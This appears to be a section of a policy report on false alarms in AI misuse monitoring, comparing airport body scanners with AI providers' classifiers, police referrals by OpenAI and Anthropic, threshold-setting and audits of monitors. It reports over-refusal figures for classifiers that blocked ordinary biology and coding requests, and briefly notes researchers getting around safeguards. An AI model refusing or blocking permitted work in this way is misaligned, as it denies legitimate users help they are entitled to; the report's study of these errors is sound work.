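A human reviewer can also repeat the software's mistake. Kashmir Hill reported one such case in The New York Times in August 2022. The previous year, a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted to see pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. A person at Google reviewed them and agreed. Google closed the father's account and reported him.

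He appealed and explained the medical reason, but Google rejected the appeal. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. He lost years of email and photos, as well as his phone number, which was also with Google.

Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. The reviewers were looking for an innocent explanation in the same photos the software had wrongly flagged, but the photos didn't show that the nurse had asked for them. Human review is therefore limited by the evidence reviewers have, and an appeal should let the user add evidence from outside the flagged content.

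### More false alarms with a less revealing screen

Airports faced the same base-rate problem when software replaced the officers who looked at images. Almost no passenger carries a bomb, so nearly every alarm is either false or set off by something harmless in a pocket. In 2011, ProPublica collected results from several tests.

| Test | Who or what searched for objects | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
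| Seattle-Tacoma, 1996 | People new to the machine | 31% |
| The same images, 2000 | Early software at high sensitivity | 38.5% |
| The same images, 2000 | Early software at low sensitivity | 17% |
| Hamburg, 2010–2011 | Software | 54% |
| Rome and Milan, 2011 | Software | 23% |
| Manchester, X-ray machines | Officers who viewed images | Under 5% |

The Hamburg trial was the largest test of the software, with 809,000 passengers and two scanners made by L-3. The scanners stopped nearly seven in ten passengers. Some had forgotten coins or tissues, but 54% of all passengers were stopped with nothing on them. The German interior ministry blamed sweat, buttons or folds in clothing for the false alarms on 39% of passengers, and movement during the scan for those on another 10%. It couldn't explain the remaining 5%.

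L-3 suggested that staff hadn't prepared passengers properly. The ministry denied this and produced the flyer telling passengers to remove belts, boots and sweaters. Germany's interior minister said the scanners detected objects well but weren't yet suitable for general use, as Good Morning America reported.

These tests can't all be compared directly. Manchester's low rate came from X-ray machines, which aren't affected by sweat, so it's weak evidence about whether people or software raise fewer false alarms. France made a fairer comparison by testing millimeter-wave scanners with and without the software on more than 8,000 passengers in Paris. It didn't publish the rates, but a spokesman told ProPublica that false alarms were more common with the software.

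The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached the same conclusion from American laboratory tests between 2009 and 2012. *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) reports that scanners with the generic outline had a higher false alarm rate than scanners whose images officers examined. The public version omits the rates.

So a less revealing screen can lead to more pat-downs. An officer who saw the image could often recognize sweat or a shirt button and let the passenger go. After the change, the officer saw only a yellow box and had to touch the passenger to find out what had caused it. Some passengers would accept a higher chance of a pat-down to keep officers from seeing an image of their body, but others would prefer the image.

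The early American tests suggest that the number of false alarms depends a lot on the threshold. For every 1,000 harmless scans, the software would have raised 75 more false alarms than the human viewers at high sensitivity, but 140 fewer at low sensitivity. At lower sensitivity, the software would normally also miss more weapons. L-3 attributed the differences between countries partly to the settings each country had chosen.

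Privacy rules also made the software harder to improve. Airport machines didn't save scans, so developers lacked the thousands of real examples they needed to teach the software what ordinary clothing looks like. An AI provider that keeps no conversations has the same problem. Anthropic gave reducing false positives as one reason for its 30-day retention rule. Users could supply some of the missing examples by volunteering conversations that were wrongly flagged.

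### Some people get most of the false alarms

In the American laboratory tests, GAO found that overweight and obese passengers set off more false alarms than passengers of normal weight. Turbans and wigs also raised the false alarm rate.

Sherman (2023), a GAO director, told Congress about similar problems at airports in *Aviation Security*. GAO held 12 discussion groups with screening officers at four airports, and officers in every group had seen the scanners react frequently to certain passengers, including transgender people and those with religious headwear or some hairstyles. For example, the scanner couldn't adequately screen heavy braids, which led to extra searches of Black women. A representative of the Sikh Coalition had told Congress in 2019 that Sikhs were virtually guaranteed extra screening because of their turbans.

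Before each scan, the officer pressed a blue or pink button according to whether the passenger looked male or female. A passenger could face extra screening if the officer guessed wrong. Transgender passengers could also set off alarms at the chest or groin, depending on their transition.

By June 2023 the TSA had installed new software at about 340 airports, which removed the need for the two buttons. At about 20 airports where the agency collected data, 25% to 27% of passengers received a pat-down, down from about 52% the year before. These figures include people who had left something in a pocket, so they aren't false positive rates, but the drop is still large. It came 12 years after the TSA introduced the generic outline.

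The reduction lasted through fiscal year 2024, according to a later update to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2022), and the TSA planned another software change for 2026. But the TSA still hadn't shown GAO whether its screening followed its own rules against discrimination. The average passenger is now less likely to get a pat-down, but it's unclear how much the change helped Sikh passengers who wear turbans.

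#### How an average conceals unequal errors

The same thing can happen with AI users. Suppose 100,000 of the 100 million conversations come from people who test companies' defenses for a living, and the detector wrongly flags 50,000 of those conversations. If everyone else's conversations produce another 50,000 false flags, the overall false alarm rate is still only 0.1%. But a security tester's conversation is 1,000 times as likely to set off a false alarm as anyone else's.

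Novelists who write about murder, doctors who ask about lethal doses and people who study extremist propaganda are also at risk of being wrongly flagged, because their conversations contain the words and technical details that a detector looks for. Like the security firm's agent, someone who discusses such a subject every day may collect dozens of false flags.

A provider should measure false positives separately for the groups most likely to suffer from them. It could do this without recording every user's occupation, by asking volunteers from each group for test conversations and counting how many its detector flags.

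### How often AI classifiers block innocent requests

Some recent classifiers rarely interfere with ordinary use. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have blocked only 0.05% of traffic, though it covered a small set of weapons topics.

Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with much broader safeguards. Its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests go to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

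This is the share of sessions with at least one rerouted request, so it includes both real misuse and false alarms. Nearly all of the affected users were probably innocent, because serious misuse is rare. If the true rate was 4%, for example, 4 million of every 100 million sessions would include a rerouted request. Users can usually tolerate a weaker answer, but no provider could justify having people read 4 million conversations.

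#### Blocks that Anthropic intends

Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this "safety margin" makes its classifiers more likely to catch harmful requests. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier. It blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

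In July, Anthropic published the rules for its cybersecurity classifiers, which divide requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
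| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, studying existing malware | Allow |

A penetration tester, like the security firm, falls into the second category. Anthropic wouldn't count blocking the tester as a classifier error, because the classifier did what Anthropic trained it to do. The tester, whom a client has hired to do this work, would probably disagree. Anyone comparing providers' false positive rates should therefore check whether those rates include innocent people whom the rules themselves exclude.

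#### Biology questions

The biology safeguards were even broader, and at launch they blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic accepted this because misuse of biology could be catastrophic and a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when the safeguards interfered. If the test counted every blocked question as wrong, the safeguards blocked roughly two in five questions.

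In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, Fable then sent about 85% fewer biology-related questions to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change most helped people who were asking about symptoms or lab results, studying biology, or caring for patients. Fable still rerouted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

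Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same 85% figure for the September launch of Fable 5.1. This is probably the same improvement reported in August, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5.1 uses the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Axios also reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The new model's cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

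These improvements came within three months of the launch, so at least some of the early false alarms were avoidable. They also suggest that starting with a broad block can work if the provider then narrows it.

#### Errors that users can't see

Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company said that visible safeguards have to be stronger and take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said it could target hidden ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. Within days Anthropic called its decision to hide the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff," apologized, and began showing users when they rerouted a request.

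Users can report an error only if they know about it. Outsiders can also measure blocking when it is visible. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous researcher asked the model harmless exam questions and recorded which ones the classifier refused. This method wouldn't work if the model answered normally while the monitor raised a flag in the background.

All the figures above concern blocking. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many of the flags that lead to a closer review are wrong. That number matters more for judging a misuse monitor, because a closer review may result in a stranger reading the conversation or the user losing their account.

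### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm a correct flag prevents and how much a false flag costs the innocent user. Let H be the harm that the provider prevents by inspecting a real case, C the cost of inspecting an innocent one, and p the probability that a flagged conversation is real misuse. Inspection is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives (1 − p) / p < H / C, so the provider must inspect fewer than H / C innocent people for each real case. If catching one case prevents 200 times as much harm as a wrongful inspection causes, the provider should accept up to 200 wrongful inspections per case.

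Nobody can measure H and C exactly, but any threshold implies an assumption about their ratio. It's better to write that assumption down than to let an engineer make it without realizing it.

The provider should also look at what each change in the threshold adds, since the average can be misleading. Here are three possible settings for the detector in the earlier example. The strict and middle settings are also invented.

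| Setting | Real cases flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Innocent conversations per real case, on average | Extra innocent conversations per extra real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 10,000 | 14 | – |
| Middle | 850 | 30,000 | 35 | 133 |
| Loose | 950 | 100,000 | 105 | 700 |

With a limit of 200 innocent conversations per real case, the provider should choose the middle setting, even though the loose setting averages only 105. Going from the middle setting to the loose one adds 100 real cases and 70,000 innocent conversations, or 700 for each added case.

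A provider could set its thresholds as follows:

1. **List what can happen after a flag.** The possibilities include a weaker answer, a pause, a request for an explanation, a person reading an excerpt, a person reading everything, and a closed account. Each has a different cost for an innocent user, so each needs its own threshold.
2. **Set a limit for each kind of harm.** The provider decides how many innocent users it would put through each response to catch one real case. People outside the detection team should take part, including some from the groups that false alarms affect most.
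3. **Measure the errors at several settings.** Planted examples show how much misuse the detector catches, and ordinary conversations show how often it is wrong. Since real misuse is so rare, the provider needs a very large sample of ordinary conversations to measure the false positive rate well. Even a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 false flags in the example, has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a sample of 3,000, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05.
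4. **Choose the loosest setting within the limit.** The provider uses the extra innocent users per extra real case, as in the table, and checks the result for security testers and other high-risk groups separately.
5. **Test it without consequences.** A monitor should have a trial on real traffic, as Anthropic's weapons classifier did, before its flags can cost anyone an account.

The procedure would lead to different responses for different kinds of misuse:

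| Suspected misuse | What software can do on weak evidence | When a person should read the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Limit how many messages the account can produce | Rarely, because counts and timing are usually enough |
| Breaking into a company's network | Pause the action and ask for proof of permission | When a second check agrees and the user's explanation doesn't resolve the flag |
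| Work on a biological weapon | Withhold the answer, even if the user is probably innocent | After one strong flag, even if only a few in a hundred such flags are right |

Biological weapons justify more intrusion because the harm could be enormous, but with a large enough H, the formula would justify reading almost anything. The provider should therefore count only the harm that the inspection itself would prevent. If a classifier has already blocked the dangerous answer, reading the conversation may still help the provider find the user's other accounts, but it prevents less harm than the whole attack would cause.

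#### Correcting a false alarm

Even a good threshold will flag some innocent users. The provider should tell them which category of misuse they were flagged for, unless that would help a real attacker. It should also let them submit evidence, such as a client's authorization or a doctor's request, and have someone other than the first reviewer decide the appeal.

Once the provider has cleared a user, it should restore the account, delete the flagged content, and end any extended retention period. It should also not count the old flag as evidence if the user is flagged again. Otherwise a novelist could lose an account because of five flags that the provider had already recognized as mistakes.

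Verifying users can prevent some repeated false alarms. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, and the company planned a similar program for cybersecurity with Mythos 5.1. This helps the people who would otherwise trigger the most false alarms, though it requires them to tell Anthropic who they are. A stolen verified account would be more useful to an attacker, so the provider should keep checking these accounts for other signs of misuse.

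The provider also has to keep counting after launch, since users and attackers change their behavior. The TSA's scanners could already count scans, alarms and the locations of alarms on the body, but GAO found that headquarters didn't collect the data. GAO recommended that the agency start recording the results of pat-downs once it had networked the machines, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented. An AI provider could avoid this mistake by recording the outcome of every inspection as "misuse," "innocent" or "unclear," without keeping the conversation, and by adjusting each threshold when the results move outside the limit.

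## Opening a flagged conversation and reporting a user

Some flags lead a person at the provider to read the conversation, and a few of those lead the provider to call the police. Disclosure is then no longer limited for that user, because a stranger reads their private messages and an officer may get their name and address. The provider needs rules on who can take each step and on what evidence. These decisions mostly concern consumer accounts, since some business customers have their own staff review flags.

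### OpenAI's process for suspected violence

In April 2026 OpenAI described what happens when its systems detect possible violence on ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation.
2. Trained staff read the flagged content, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on.
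3. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.
4. If the user has committed a bannable offense, OpenAI closes the account, can ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," OpenAI notifies the police.

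The test in the last step is looser than it sounds, because a user can meet it without stating a target, a means or a time. OpenAI reasons that someone planning violence may not discuss all three with a chatbot. That seems right, but such a loose test leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgment. OpenAI didn't publish the structured criteria or say who makes the final decision.

OpenAI doesn't report threats of self-harm to the police, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). ChatGPT suggests crisis services instead. In rare cases OpenAI alerts a teenager's parents, who get only the information they need to keep the child safe and can't read the conversation. This policy is hard to apply when someone talks about killing another person and then themselves, as two of the users below allegedly did.

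### Cases OpenAI reviewed and didn't report

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before killing herself. These figures come from the police, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and closed the account but didn't tell the police.

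OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026). The staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning," which was the threshold at the time. The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back missed this account, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

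Closing an account does much less to stop a shooting than to stop a cyberattack. A hacker may rely on the model to carry out the attack, but someone planning a shooting can still get a gun without it. Once the account is closed, the provider also can no longer see what that person says next.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its reporting criteria more flexible and would report the same account today. The company had begun revising them with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so the new criteria may well have existed before the attack. If they did, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently closed and perhaps found this one. Any provider that loosens its criteria should recheck its most serious recent cases against the new criteria.

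OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its detection thresholds. Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police might have found grounds to act, or just a teenager who had written disturbing things but done nothing illegal.

In an American lawsuit, a woman accuses OpenAI of a different mistake. She alleges that the company's systems flagged her stalker's account for "mass casualty weapons," and that OpenAI suspended it but restored it after a human review, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. The man later faced four felony charges, including for bomb threats. Her allegations are not court findings, but if they are accurate, the software was right to raise a flag in both cases and the human reviewers made the wrong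 decision.

### Users whom OpenAI and Anthropic reported

#### The analyst in Florida

OpenAI's report to the FBI about Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, has the best-established outcome. Huxiu, drawing on the arrest warrant, reports that he told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her with flowers in her gym's parking lot, and shooting her and then himself if she refused to take him back. The FBI passed the logs to the local sheriff's office about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared them with his text messages to her.

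Zhou pleaded guilty to making threats to kill or injure, cyberstalking and a charge related to his use of a communication device, according to court documents cited in CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos*. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder* (2026) reports a sentence of eight years' probation. He has to wear an ankle monitor for the first two years and can't contact her or own a gun.

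His plea establishes that he committed the offenses, but not whether he would have killed anyone. The detectives also knew from evidence outside the chat that he had kept texting and calling his ex-girlfriend from temporary numbers after she tried to block him. OpenAI's reviewers couldn't have known this unless he mentioned it.

#### The father in Brazil

OpenAI also told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, and the FBI informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports the police's account that, over about two months, the farmer's conversations pointed to a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, carry out attacks and take his own life.

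He spent 54 days in custody. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that he was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He had not been cleared, and Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the evidence has a serious flaw, because a message like "Yes, I'll do it on Sunday" could confirm a real plan or accept a suggestion for a story scene, depending on what the chatbot had just said. Experts interviewed by Diniz also raised a general concern about using chat logs without their full context.

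#### Anthropic's two reports

*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida arrest that followed a report by Anthropic. On September 26, 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she allegedly said she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home. Court records show a felony charge from September 30, with a first hearing set for November 2. The sheriff says she told investigators that she uses AI like a diary. The charge is unproven, and these records do not establish that she planned an attack.

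The charge also raises the question of whether monitoring helps make a message to Claude a crime. Florida's law covers written threats of a mass shooting if the writer sends them in a way that lets another person view them, so threats in a private diary wouldn't count. A message to Claude may count only because Anthropic's staff can read it.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses another report, which Anthropic had made in August. On a Friday afternoon, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday at 9 a.m. and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police hadn't arrested or charged him.

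Four days is a long time to wait if the threat was credible. Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own chief executive, which makes it hard to be impartial. Someone outside the company should probably approve or review such reports.

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. Brinsa doesn't object to either report, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained who decides, how fast, or what threshold they use. Users can't tell from the policy whether a dark joke will be ignored or lead to a visit from deputies.

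### How many reports there are, and how many are wrong

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July through September. That is a little over two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian father.

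According to Rijo, OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also didn't say how many proved unfounded. Without that figure, nobody outside OpenAI can judge its threshold for reporting users. If 100 of 200 reports concerned real plans, OpenAI reported one harmless person for each dangerous one, but if only 4 did, it reported 49 harmless people for each dangerous one.

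OpenAI publishes more about child safety. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The center reviews these reports before sending them to the police, according to an earlier OpenAI report on child safety. Reports about violence have no comparable clearinghouse. They go to the FBI or to police forces, which may have little experience judging chatbot conversations.

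OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. It has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data" but hasn't committed to particular numbers. The most useful addition would be the outcome of each referral. OpenAI could ask the police to reply with one word, such as "charged," "helped," "unfounded" or "open." Some forces won't answer, but even incomplete figures would be much better than just the total number of referrals. A case without charges isn't necessarily a false alarm, since a police visit may have calmed someone down.

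### Choosing a threshold for police reports

The main argument for a low reporting threshold is that the police can check things the provider can't, such as whether the user owns a gun, has a violent record or has been following the person they threaten. The provider therefore doesn't need to be sure before it reports a user, and an unnecessary police visit does little harm compared with a murder.

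Supporters can also point to therapists' duty to protect. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, which may mean warning that person. This duty goes beyond reporting the threat to the police, which the psychologist had already done. Zhou's ex-girlfriend didn't know about his threats either, according to what he told ChatGPT.

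The comparison has limits. A therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions, while a reviewer is reading text from a stranger who may be joking, writing fiction or venting. The provider often won't know who a user means by "my ex", so it may have no way to warn her except through the police.

A high threshold protects people from wrongful arrest and from armed officers arriving during a mental health crisis. It also saves police time. In an invented example, a provider's 200 reports per quarter include 40 real plans, and a lower threshold would produce 2,000 reports with 50 real plans. The provider would find ten more plans but also report 1,790 more harmless people. At ten hours per report, the extra cases would occupy about 40 full-time officers. The police would also find nothing in 39 of every 40 cases, so they might start to treat every case as routine, including the real ones.

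Preventing ten murders would probably justify that harm, but most people who describe a murder to a chatbot presumably never commit one. The disagreement over the threshold depends largely on how many of the extra plans people would have carried out, and nobody has good data on this.

A low threshold may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. Huxiu warns that users who fear monitoring may censor themselves, which makes those who need help harder to notice. There is some evidence of this from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states with different duty-to-warn laws and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One study of state homicide rates can't settle the matter, and its result may not apply to chatbots, but it suggests that a reporting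 duty could cause deaths as well as prevent them.

On balance, the threshold should be fairly low for having a trained person look at a possible threat and considerably higher for reporting the user to the police. Milder responses can cover some of the cases in between. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end a chat when the user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and possibly to pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending the chat is also risky, because the chatbot may be the only one trying to talk the user out of violence.

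#### What the law requires

In the US, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose user data in an emergency but doesn't require it to. US law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities, although it isn't obvious that a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

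After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes, as The Logic reported. The commitments in O'Leary's letter were voluntary.

A legal duty to report users would give companies a common threshold and make it harder for a company to stay silent to avoid bad publicity. But if the law punishes only missed reports, companies will report almost anything, because a wrong report harms the innocent user rather than the company. A better law would protect companies that follow a documented procedure in good faith, whether or not they report, and would require them to publish how many reports proved unfounded.

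### A staged procedure

OpenAI's reviewers can apparently consider the surrounding conversation and the user's past behavior from the first human review. A provider could instead show reviewers less at first and reveal more only as the evidence of misuse grows.

| Stage | What the provider discloses | Who decides to go ahead | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt | To a reviewer: the flagged message and a few around it, from both sides, without the user's name | The system, under a written rule | A flag above the threshold for human review |
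| Whole conversation | To the same reviewer: the full text, still without the name | The reviewer, with a logged reason | A possible threat that isn't clearly fiction, a quotation or a joke |
| Account history | To an investigator: related conversations and the user's identity | A second approver | Signs of intent, such as a real target, a weapon or preparations |
| Police report | To the police: the relevant exchanges, the user's name and contact details | Two people, with expert advice in difficult cases | A credible risk of serious harm soon |

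Reviewers should be able to resolve many flags by reading only the excerpt. If a novelist's scene about a poisoning sets off the detector, the messages around it will probably mention a chapter or a character. If reviewers resolve 900 of 1,000 flags this way, they open 100 full conversations instead of 1,000. But an excerpt can make a threat look less serious than it is. In the Florida case, the alleged threat and the message about the gun came almost a day apart, so a reviewer who saw only the first would not have known about the gun. A reviewer who needs the full conversation should therefore be able to open it within minutes.

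Before opening anything beyond the excerpt, the reviewer should record the reason in a log they can't edit later. One sentence is enough, such as "The excerpt names a real school and a date." Writing it down makes the reviewer consider whether the reason is good enough, and lets someone else check it afterwards.

#### The second approver

Requiring a second reviewer to approve each report reduces wrongful reports but misses more real threats. Suppose each reviewer would report 10% of the harmless users who reach the last stage and 90% of the dangerous ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must agree, they report 1% of the harmless users and 81% of the dangerous ones.

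A third reviewer could fix this by deciding the cases on which the first two disagree. Under the same assumptions, the three would report 2.8% of the harmless users and 97.2% of the dangerous ones. Both rates are better than a single reviewer's. As with automated checks, mistakes that the reviewers share would make the real gain smaller.

The second approver should also check decisions not to report. OpenAI's mistake over Tumbler Ridge was to close the account without telling the police, and an approver who checked only police reports wouldn't have reviewed that decision.

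If someone seems likely to act within hours, one approver should be able to call the police immediately, and the second should review the decision right afterwards. Both have to be available at night and on weekends.

#### What the police receive

The report should include both sides of the relevant exchanges and leave out unrelated conversations, such as questions about the user's health or marriage. It should also give reasons for doubt, for example that the user often writes horror stories. The provider should preserve the full conversation under seal so that a defense lawyer can ask for it. Otherwise, omitting material to protect the user's privacy could keep evidence from the user's lawyer.

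#### Notice and appeal

Users should eventually learn that a person read their conversation, even if the review led to no action. Some will find the notice upsetting, but without it they can't complain about a reviewer who had no good reason to look. Telling users immediately could be dangerous, since a stalker who learns of a report may retaliate against the victim.

American wiretap law offers a workable compromise. The government generally must notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but a judge can postpone the notice for good cause. A provider could similarly notify affected users within a set period by default and require an approver to sign off on each delay.

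OpenAI already lets users appeal bans, but restoring an account doesn't withdraw a police report, and officers may still be acting on the report. If the provider decides it misread a conversation, it should send a written correction to everyone who received the report. In the Brazilian case, the correction would have to reach the FBI, the Ministry of Justice and the state police, ideally while the man was still in custody.

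## Checking that the monitor does what its operator says

When officers still looked at airport scanner images of passengers' bodies, a second officer could have checked the same image and noticed a missed object. With the generic outline, an "OK" looks the same whether the passenger has nothing hidden or the software has failed. Limiting what a misuse monitor reveals also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to see. Staff who receive only a category and a severity can't tell a correct flag from a false one, and they receive nothing when the monitor misses something.

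Auditors have to answer four separate questions, because a monitor can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a monitor that never flags anyone produces no false positives but misses all misuse.

| Question | Main method | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does it catch what it should? | Planted test cases | Misuse that the testers didn't think of |
| Whom does it flag wrongly? | A random sample of flags, which people read with the user's consent or as cleared staff | Users who refuse, and mistakes that reviewers share with the software |
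| Does anything beyond the flag leave the system? | Access logs that nobody can alter unnoticed | Access by a route that the log doesn't cover |
| Is the running software the approved software? | Remote attestation, a signed hardware statement of which program is running | Unfair rules in the approved program |

### Planting test cases

The US government tests airport checkpoints by sending people through them with hidden test items. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog, ran eight rounds of covert tests on passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and 2015. The 2015 round tested the generic-outline software and the officers who respond to it. In *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016), the inspector general told a Senate committee that the results were "troubling and disappointing."

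The results are secret, but a figure leaked. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that the checkpoints had failed 67 of 70 tests. If the tests were typical, 70 are enough to conclude that the true detection rate was probably below about 12%.

The figure covers the whole checkpoint, so it could include both items that the software missed and items that it marked but the officer then failed to find. Roth blamed both technology and human error for the weaknesses in screening. The TSA had believed that the software found objects about as well as officers who looked at images, and the public results neither confirm nor refute this.

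An AI provider's auditor can run similar tests from ordinary-looking accounts. For each failed test, the auditor should record whether the software raised no flag, a reviewer dismissed the flag, or the customer never opened the alert. A test of the software alone would have counted OpenAI's monitoring before the Tumbler Ridge shooting as a success, because the software flagged the attacker's account, even though staff then decided not to call the police.

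Planted tests are good for privacy because nobody has to read a real user's conversation. Their main weakness is that testers can plant only what they have thought of. The provider might also recognize the test accounts and treat them with special care, so the detection team shouldn't know when the tests take place or which accounts they use. Testing for an attack that unfolds over three weeks also takes three weeks. The tests themselves need checking too. GAO noted in 2019 that the TSA had found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015.

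#### Why a random sample can't find rare misuse

An auditor might instead choose 300 random conversations that the monitor didn't flag and have someone read them. Suppose none contains misuse. If the true share of misuse among unflagged conversations is r, the probability of finding none in 300 is:

(1 − r)^300

This falls to about 5% when r is 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations.

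A 1% rate is far too high to be reassuring. In the earlier example, 1% of the provider's 100 million conversations would be a million, while only 1,000 conversations were serious misuse. A monitor that caught none of those 1,000 would still pass this audit 99.7% of the time.

| Rate of missed misuse that the auditor wants to rule out | Random conversations to read, if none contains misuse |
|---|---|
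| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 2 million | About 6 million |

The detector in the example missed 50 cases, or about one in every 2 million unflagged conversations. To show that the rate was no higher than that, the auditor would have to read 6 million conversations and find nothing. At five minutes each, this would take one person about 250 years. Even then the detector would probably fail this test, because a sample of that size would contain three missed cases on average.

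The auditor needs far fewer cases with planted tests because every planted test is misuse. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of cases like those, since 0.95^59 is about 0.05. If it catches 285 out of 300, its detection rate is probably between 92% and 97%. Each kind of misuse needs its own tests, because the auditor can't infer from a good result on fraud how well the monitor detects weapons work.

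An auditor who reads unflagged conversations can still find attacks that nobody thought to plant as tests. They will find more by choosing conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold, though an attack that the detector completely fails to recognize may have a very low score.

### Reading a sample of flags

False alarms are easier to measure than missed cases because they are common among flags. A random sample of 400 flags is enough to estimate the share that are wrong to within about five percentage points, however many flags there are, but someone has to read those 400 conversations.

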